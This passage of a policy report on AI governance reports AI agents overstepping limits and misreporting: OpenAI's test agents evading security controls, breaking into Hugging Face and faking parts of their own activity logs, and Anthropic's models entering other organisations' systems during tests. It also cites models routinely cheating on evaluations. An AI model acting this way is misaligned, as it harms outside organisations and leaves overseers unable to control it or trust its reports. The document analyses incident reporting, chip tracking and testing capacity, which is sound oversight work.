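| 9 to 13 July | The agents carry out about 17,600 hacking actions and enter Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it, without naming the source |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
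| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered the systems of three organisations during tests |
| 10 August | A California official testifies that the Hugging Face incident did not have to be reported |
| Late August | Outside investigators publish their findings |
| Early September | Reuters connects OpenAI to the German website |

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. Both disclosures were voluntary. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. According to Mission Local, none of the other incidents that became public that summer met it either.

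The lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar conclusion in July by going through the definition. Nobody died or was physically injured, so only the fourth category could apply. OpenAI's agents may have deceived their developer, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task. The test was not designed to provoke a real attack on another company, which counts in favour of a duty to report. But it is hard to argue that a break-in with little financial damage materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Companies usually have to investigate to answer such questions, and the law does not require a report until they have answered them.

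A wider definition alone would not have revealed the Hugging Face attack sooner, because each deadline starts when the company discovers its own involvement. If SB 53 had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had from 20 July until 4 August to report it. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, and the EU Code's five days for a cybersecurity breach, if that limit applied, on 25 July. OpenAI made its public statement before all three dates. Shorter deadlines would not have helped either, because the company had spent a week without knowing that the attackers were its own agents.

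A report might have helped if it had come before the attack. OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. If a law had required it to report agents evading its security controls, even in a test and without harm to anyone, the 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-June, more than three weeks before the first action against Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the May activity was alarming enough to justify such a report. OpenAI limited the outside investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew.

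The German website incident better supports a wider reporting duty. Reuters revealed it about four months after it happened. If OpenAI knew about it in May, a duty covering attacks on outsiders would have brought it to a regulator by June, but no reporting duty could have helped if the company did not know.

Anthropic's three incidents fall into that last group. The company found them when it reviewed its past tests after OpenAI's disclosure. They dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so more than three months had passed. No reporting deadline would have started until the company looked, so a duty to report needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

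OpenAI opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53 but now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August it asked the state to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would closely fit the Hugging Face attack, but it would miss an agent that disables its developer's monitoring and stays within the developer's own systems. That gap matters because the independent investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

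### A wider duty that companies can afford

Arnold and Llerena would make companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. They suggest reporting unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures. An agency would adjust the list as it learned, and could drop kinds of incident that were already well understood.

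METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every unexpected act would produce more reports than the office receiving them could handle. If ten developers each filed 50 reports a year and each report took four hours to assess, the work would take 2,000 hours, or one analyst's year. If reporting every attempt to cheat raised the number of reports a hundredfold, the state would need a hundred analysts. Ziosi lists the sorting of incident information among the design choices that will shape California's system for years.

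Splitting the report in two would keep the cost down. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice while the company is still dealing with the incident and a fuller account afterwards or on request. Most events, including the one at Hugging Face, would not need a rapid response from the state, so the company could report them in batches at regular intervals. Batching would also keep the company from rushing its assessments before a launch.

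A harder problem is that companies that search carefully find more to report. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing old tests, and then received a lot of bad publicity. A less careful company would have had nothing to disclose. Arnold and Llerena note that if a reporting duty depends on a company's own risk assessments, and those assessments have no minimum standards, the company has an incentive to assess less. They propose setting such standards and letting companies anonymise and combine some reports.

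SB 53 already protects reports from disclosure under California's public records law. But that protection also keeps information from outside researchers, who identified many of the important questions about Hugging Face from public information within days. A sensible compromise is to publish a summary once the company has fixed the weakness and keep the technical details private.

### Who reads the reports

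California sends SB 53 reports to its Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's response to cyber threats, according to Cal OES's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports and allows it to pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Under the federal compute rule, BIS would have followed a company's email with detailed questions and a deadline, whereas the SB 53 form has only four items.

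A four-item report would have added little to the public record of the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena say that to learn from it, officials would need to know things including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. A "short and plain statement" can leave all of that out. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give the agency power to investigate, with help from outside auditors, because it often can't know which details it needs until something serious has happened.

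They also doubt that a state office is the right place to send reports. If reports stay in an agency with limited authority, society pays for the reporting and gets little of the benefit. Winter and Bullock similarly argue for collecting sensitive reports at the federal level, where officials are better able to protect and use them. Some state laws restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, since that information bears most directly on national security. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so American officials could learn from European reports if the United States signed one.

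Reports have some value even if nobody reads them. An employee who must write an incident report has to find out what happened, and a manager who must sign it may fix the problem first. A stored report can also help a later investigator establish when a company first saw a warning. But these benefits are small next to what a competent reader could add. In an invented example, companies spend 5 units a year writing reports, and the state could spend 1 reading them. The expected benefit is 1 if nobody reads the reports and 12 if somebody does. Spending a fifth more therefore turns a net loss of 4 into a net gain of 6. A legislature that creates a reporting duty without funding staff to read the reports leaves out the cheaper part of the system.

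### What California gained by starting early

The state received none of the summer's evidence through SB 53. Officials learned about the attacks from company announcements, the press and outside investigators. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The attorney general has opened an investigation into the OpenAI attack, but there is little sign yet that the reporting duty has changed what any official knows.

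The law may have saved time in another way. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and its replacement came into force 15 months later. After the attacks became public, he ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to recommend changes, including reports on loss-of-control incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, published two months later, include wider incident reporting, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state already had a definition of a frontier developer, an office to receive reports and a way to submit them, so the experts could amend these instead of inventing them. That shortened the lead time, although the legislature still has to pass the changes.

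A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have brought California's AI policy forward by about two years. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He said so while running for Congress, and nobody can test the claim. But it points to a weakness in the argument for starting small, because a modest law helps the next one only if its drafters leave room to expand it. Legislators narrowed SB 53 to incidents with actual harm, which spared companies a few hours of paperwork but removed the early warnings the law was meant to provide.

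Congress may now do the same. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A new group of House members from both parties also plans to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress, using contacts in industry and the intelligence community, though mandatory reports would be a more reliable source.

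California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists no summaries filed so far. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers will know why, because the press has already covered the events it omits. In a year when companies voluntarily disclosed nothing, legislators could not tell whether an empty summary meant that all was well, that the reporting threshold was too high or that companies were ignoring the law.

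## Whether chip tracking keeps future limits enforceable

Compute reports depend on companies being honest, so a government enforcing a limit on training would also need a way to find unreported clusters and chips that are no longer where their owners said they were. Chip tracking could provide one. Washington currently wants tracking in order to keep American chips out of China, but a cap on training, or the worldwide halt that MIRI wants, would need much the same records and checks. As a hedge, tracking is worth paying for only if the checks still work years from now, when someone decides to use them.

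### Four ways to follow a chip

| Method | What officials learn or control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and ownership registers | Who bought a chip and who has it now | Suppliers keep sales records; a central register is only a proposal |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents a chip's computing power, and who owns that customer | A US rule has in effect demanded them since 19 November |
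| Location verification | Whether a chip is near the place its owner reports | Inspections and Nvidia's own software are in use; no law requires the software |
| On-chip metering or licensing | How much a chip computes, or whether it runs at all | Proposed |

A register of AI chips costs little to keep but is easy to cheat. Nvidia knows who bought a chip from it, but the buyer can resell it, and each resale adds a company that officials have to question. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore proposes combining a central register with location checks. Malaysia is starting with the buyers. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

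Metering and licensing, part of the technical layer of Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposed pause button, would do the most to keep limits enforceable because they act on the chip itself. A chip with an offline licence would need a signed code for each fixed amount of work, so a chip that went missing with a month's allowance left would be useless after a month of heavy use. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans a bill next year that would require advanced processors to confirm their licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

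### What a five-millisecond reply proves

The most developed form of location verification measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes how it works. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the message and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which shows which chip answered. Engineers have already demonstrated this with Nvidia's H100 chips.

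Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so a chip connected by fibre is within 500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler might use a radio link, on which signals travel at nearly vacuum speed, so 750 kilometres is the safer limit. Cable detours and the time the chip spends signing can only make it look further away than it is. The method can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but not which building it is in.

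How much that helps depends on the distance from China. Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 12 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A 5-millisecond reply therefore rules China out. Bangkok is only some 830 kilometres from the Chinese border, so the same reply to a server there barely rules China out. Hanoi is little more than 100 kilometres from the border, so a reply there would have to arrive in well under a millisecond, and ordinary network delays might make chips fail the test even when they are where they should be.

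Attackers can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, as a commentary in the Washington Examiner points out, and an implausibly slow reply is suspicious. But Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. A small computer in Malaysia could then use the key to impersonate the chip and reply on time while the real chip works in China. They propose identifying each chip by physical traits of its hardware instead, a method that was up to 100 per cent accurate in small tests.

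Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that smugglers would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips to supply a large data centre. Enforcing a limit on frontier training requires catching projects of that size, so a check that misses a few dozen stolen chips could be good enough.

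The simplest way to evade tracking is to unplug the chip so that it stops responding to location checks. Officials then know that the chip is missing but not where it went. Response timing also reveals little about chips in ships and warehouses, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which suggests using timing as a first alarm and following up with a video tour or a visit.

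The software side is cheap. IAPS estimated that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The staff who follow up on late responses will probably cost more. If a million chips respond once a day and one in 10,000 is late for an innocent reason, officials will have 100 false alarms a day to investigate. Visits can be short if inspectors choose what to check at random. If a tenth of a 1,000-chip delivery has disappeared, an inspector who looks for 30 random serial numbers has a 96 per cent chance of noticing.

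### Megaspeed, traced on paper

American investigators had to trace the chips of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, without such a signal. According to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Commerce Department agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

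Companies on Commerce's Entity List need a licence to buy restricted American technology. Commerce did not add Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, after press reports about a relationship between a former Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had turned the case into a national scandal. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that it then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Raj reports in *Explained*, and the joint statement announced no charges against it.

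A timing check might have shortened the first stage, which took until June 2025. It could not have shortened the 17 months between the inspection and the listing, because by then officials had been suspicious enough to visit and Nvidia had been suspicious enough to stop selling. Since q depends on whether a measure works and whether officials use it, the Megaspeed case suggests that getting officials to use a measure may be harder than making it work.

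Experts then disagreed about whether the listing changed anything. Chris McGuire, a former export-control official, noted that Commerce had left out a designation that extends such listings to goods made abroad with American technology, and most Nvidia processors are made in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced processors, and a listed company's licence applications face a presumption of denial.

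### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracker

The Chip Security Act would add location checks to export law. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Foster joined three other House members on a companion bill. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reported that tens of thousands of chips a year were being smuggled past export controls.

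The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Foster's original plan gave Commerce only six months to write the rules, according to Reuters. The committee's version lets the department choose among about four kinds of mechanism. One option is a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners who know when an audit is coming can move chips in or out beforehand, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by coming at short notice.

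In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later conduct supports his account. On 30 November it announced that it would require overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming which chips a customer has and where they are, so that Commerce can audit them.

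CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to some of these providers, while The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) says it applies to all that rent out Nvidia's chips. Nvidia will also check sites after delivery, but it has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since halted those sales.

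The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The Act would tell officials where chips are but would not let them switch off a chip found in the wrong place, so it would supply evidence for a future limit without enforcing one.

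### The cost of starting a year late

A feature built into new chips spreads only as fast as new chips replace old ones. If the world's installed compute grows by a factor g each year and every new chip has the feature, then after t years, ignoring retirements, the share of compute with the feature is

1 − g^(−t)

Nobody publishes an official count of AI chips, so g is an estimate. A register would supply that count. The table covers three doubling times.

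| Installed compute doubles every | g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 70% | 91% | 97% |

Recent growth is probably nearer the bottom row. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 1.5-billion-fold rise over fourteen years in the compute used to train top models, or about 4.5-fold a year. The total stock has probably grown more slowly, since developers also made their largest runs bigger by using a larger share of their chips.

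Delaying a tracking feature by a year multiplies the untracked compute at every later date by g, the factor by which the world's compute grows each year. With g at 3.3, a feature introduced today leaves about 3 per cent of compute untracked in three years, and one introduced a year from now leaves about 9 per cent. The delay adds 2.3 times today's entire stock to the untracked compute. Even 97 per cent coverage in three years would leave untracked as much compute as the whole world has today, which is enough for any training run that companies can now afford.

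This arithmetic matters most for meters and licences, which need new hardware. If engineers took three years to design a reliable meter, 70 per cent of compute would have one a year after the first chips shipped, or four years after the decision. A timing check can run as software on chips that already have signing keys, so a government could require it later and still reach many older chips, provided their owners cooperated. Hardware research is therefore the best reason to start early. Postponing a software mandate does less harm, mainly by giving officials less practice.

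### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese developer that can rent a chip in Malaysia doesn't have to smuggle one. In 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule left unclear whether it covered renting out a chip's computing power, and that data centres emerged in South-East Asia to sell it. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips abroad. Location verification would not have detected a problem, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

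BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will be used in a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies, or companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, more compute than about 750 H100 chips provide. The rule counts linked data centres as one. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.

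The rule requires exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers, and a data centre's refusal to answer is a warning sign they must resolve before selling, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already sell this much compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media.

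A limit of 750 chips is strict compared with the 2024 reporting proposal. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 750 of them have less than a hundredth of the computing power of the clusters BIS wanted companies to report. But 750 chips can still train a capable model. DeepSeek's reported $6 million for its V3 training run would buy 3 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each, and 750 chips would supply those in 4,000 hours, less than six months.

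Courts may also weaken the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that selling computing power was outside export law, and it had backed a bill to give itself authority over such sales. BIS now says the 2023 rule covered rentals all along. Nvidia says it supports legislation that would settle the question. If Congress doesn't pass it, a future cap on rented compute would rest on the same doubtful authority.

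### How long the lever lasts

The Justice Department says prosecutors have charged 17 people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, which fits the estimate of tens of thousands a year. Nvidia calls the diversion authorities have found a drop in the ocean beside the capacity China already has. That may be true of China's total compute, but it may be the wrong comparison for a limit on single training runs. If 50,000 smuggled H100s ran in one cluster at a third of full speed, they would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about ten weeks. If tracking stopped 90% of them, the remaining 5,000 would need almost two years.

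Better algorithms then gradually erase this advantage. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then in a little over three years the 5,000 chips will be able to do what 50,000 can do today. If it falls to a third every year, this takes about two years. A measure that cuts the available compute by a factor of k delays a given ability by ln k / ln r years, where r is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. Cutting smuggling a hundredfold instead of tenfold therefore only doubles the delay. Because tracking only delays a given ability, a government that wanted to limit training would need to decide in advance how to use the extra time.

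Distributed training undermines the assumption that dangerous projects are large and in one place. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, so developers link them with very fast networks. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each site must send 200 gigabytes per update. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, that takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the run takes 17 times as long as it would in one building. If they exchange updates once every 100 steps, it takes only 16 per cent longer, though the model may learn less from each step. The Commerce Department has anticipated this by counting linked data centres together, but it can enforce that rule only if someone can detect the links.

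Running finished models makes some forms of chip monitoring less effective and others more valuable. Many separate copies of a model can serve users or act as agents with no fast link between sites, so an inspector looking for one big cluster would miss them. But if what a model can achieve depends more on how long it runs and how many copies run at once, a country's total number of chips matters more, and checks on individual chips become more valuable. Location verification handles this case better than a training threshold does because it tracks every chip, whatever its owner uses it for.

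Published weights are the hardest case for chip tracking. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is only four to eight months behind, and several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models. Once a model is published, an outsider needs only enough chips to run a copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of 13 H100s, and no tracking scheme will reliably detect 13 missing chips. If the danger comes from what many people could each do with one copy, chip tracking is close to useless once the weights are published, and the value of q falls to whatever remains of the lag.

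China's own chips are also outside the scheme. Huawei has allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Chips that Chinese factories make in future will not respond to American servers.

Given these figures, tracking is a fairly good tool against the largest projects for the next few years, but a poor one against small users or a rival state with its own chip supply. The figures also weaken the case for postponing it, because tracking becomes less effective as algorithms improve, whereas an inspectorate becomes more skilled with time.

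### Objections from owners and foreign buyers

Nvidia's slogan against the Chip Security Act was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." An extra function in a chip's software gives hackers one more thing to attack, and *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that a mandate would do more harm than good. CAIS Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the act explicitly forbids the features Nvidia's slogan lists. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing. Companies could still add one, and the licensing in Foster's bill would probably count as one. People who are comfortable with location checks alone have reason to ask Congress for an actual prohibition, which would rule out the strongest form of future limit.

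Grunewald's timing check is less intrusive than its critics suggest, since it uses keys that modern chips already have for other purposes. It reveals the chip's identity and a maximum distance, but nothing about the work the chip is doing. Supporters add that data centres cut off from the internet could choose audits instead, and that companies, rather than the government, would hold the evidence. The remaining risk is that the combined records would show who owns the world's large clusters and roughly where they are, which would interest thieves and foreign armies. Fleet Intelligence puts much of this information with one company. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a design in which chips only confirm that they are still together. This would reveal less, but would still expose a buyer who moved part of a delivery elsewhere.

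Foreign customers may prefer chips that American agencies can't track. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, noted that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip, citing claims that Nvidia's chips have location tracking and can be shut down remotely. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil now need an American licence anyway, so tracking could benefit them if proof of location helped them get one. That benefit won't persuade buyers who can turn to another supplier. If tracking drove enough of them to Chinese chips, later American limits could cover only a smaller share of compute.

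A worldwide limit would need China to accept similar checks on its own territory. Location checks designed for export control are a poor model for this because they are meant to keep chips out of China and one side runs the servers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues for funding methods now that let rival states confirm compliance without exposing each other's secrets, because the methods available later will determine which agreements governments can make. This research would not restrict anyone, and it would have to start well before governments needed the results.

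## Whether evaluation and licensing capacity can be built in a hurry

A register of chips shows officials where someone could train a dangerous model, but finding out whether a particular model is dangerous requires testing it. Winter and Bullock list skilled testers among the things a government needs years to build up. The case for hiring testers early depends on whether that is true.

### Testing, auditing and permission to release

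People who talk about "licensing AI" can mean arrangements with very different effects on companies.

| Arrangement | What it limits on the first day | Preparatory? |
|---|---|---|
| A government team that can test models | Nothing | Yes |
| A licence for firms that audit developers | Who may sell audits | Mostly |
| A licence to develop or release a model | Every model the law covers, until an official approves it | No |

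Licensing auditors restricts releases, rather than just preparing for restrictions, if a law also requires developers to pass an audit before release, because the auditor's approval then works like a permit. Licensing either auditors or model releases also requires the government team, because officials who can't test models can't judge applications to release them or tell good auditors from bad ones.

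### Three testing bodies since 2023

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | January 2024 |
| Money | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety |
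| Testing | Since November 2023, on more than 30 models | First published test of an unreleased model in November 2024; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Could not demand access to models until August 2026 |

Britain's record is the best evidence that a government can move fast. UK AISI grew out of a task force that ministers announced in April 2023 with £100 million, and it began evaluating models about seven months later, in November, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Building a deep staff took longer. AISI had just over 30 technical staff, by an early count on its website, and now has more than 100, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against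 AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026.

CAISI has done a lot with a small budget. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that it runs some tests in classified settings. Its budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts the loan as well and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs the agency about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 technical employees and no computing.

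CAISI has problems besides money. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor resigned after a few months. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June administration officials told the agency to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that by October the agency had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three senior agency officials to the White House. A count of staff or tests would miss these events, but they all lower q, the chance that the capability still works and officials use it.

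CAISI tested Anthropic's models shortly before the US government restricted them in June 2026, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the UK's cyber security agency. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

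The EU passed its AI law first and then had to hire people to enforce it. In 2024 the Commission planned an office of more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Reaching that size took about two years. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, who would evaluate the largest models, months after applications had closed. Forty of the 140 staff work on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

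The office has much stronger legal powers than the other two bodies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers took effect more than five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

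How long a government needs therefore depends on which capability it wants. A rich state with willing developers needed seven months to begin testing, and building a team of a hundred took two to three years. The EU took longer than either of these to gain legal power over companies.

### How drug reviewers learned their job

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained its licensing powers over several decades. Congress passed the first general federal drug law in 1906. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people, it required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it also required proof that they worked.

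The 1962 law left the FDA with a backlog of several thousand products that it had let onto the market since 1938 without evidence of effectiveness, and far too few scientists to judge them. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose panels of outside experts finished most of the reviews in about three years. The FDA took until the 1980s to act on them, partly because manufacturers fought the findings in hearings and in court. It eventually judged about a thousand of the products ineffective.

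A shortage of reviewers also delayed new drugs. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, in return for meeting review deadlines. Over the next several years the agency added hundreds of people, and the typical approval time fell from about two years to about one.

The FDA's history offers evidence on both sides of whether capacity can be built quickly. Outside experts did in three years what the agency could not have done alone, and more money let it hire more reviewers. But the agency receiving that money already had decades of experience and settled procedures, and the outside panels could not defend a decision in court. An AI regulator that hired good contractors in an emergency would still need its own lawyers and officials to turn their findings into an order that could survive a legal challenge.

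### Loans, contractors and AI tools

Washington had a small test of improvised capacity in the spring of 2026. After Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved able to carry out large cyberattacks largely on their own, the White House hurriedly formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the banks. IFP reports that weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. Officials could meet quickly, but they had no arrangement for getting the model to the people who needed to examine it.

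New evaluators learn much of the job from experienced ones, so the team's initial size matters. In a hypothetical emergency that requires 60 evaluators, each experienced evaluator can train two newcomers a year, so the team triples every year.

| Starting point | Time to reach the needed capacity |
|---|---|
| 5 evaluators | 27 months |
| 5, plus 10 experts on loan | 15 months |
| 5, with AI tools that double each person's output | 20 months |
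| 5, with both the loans and the tools | 8 months |
| 20 evaluators | 12 months |

Together, the shortcuts bring the delay close to what the UK managed in 2023. A permanent core of 20 evaluators shortens the delay nearly as much without depending on anyone's goodwill. At IFP's figure, the 15 additional people would cost about $5 million a year. The core would also make the shortcuts work better, because a team that started with 20 evaluators, ten experts on loan and the same tools would already have the capacity it needed.

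The American government can borrow staff from other agencies, bring in academics for a time, or accept guest researchers, whom CAISI invites on NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. A Senate bill would extend special authority to hire technical experts until 2035 and set security rules for temporary fellows, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). IFP thinks that loans from other agencies are useful stopgaps but would not suffice even for a limited version of CAISI. Borrowing staff also works badly in a widespread crisis, because the agencies and companies that employ the best people will want them back.

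Contractors can build tests as well as run them. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of chemistry questions meant to help agencies judge a model's risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). IFP expects the hardest work to come first, since a good set of tests can last for years. That seems optimistic for the abilities that improve fastest, because a test is of little use once every new model passes it.

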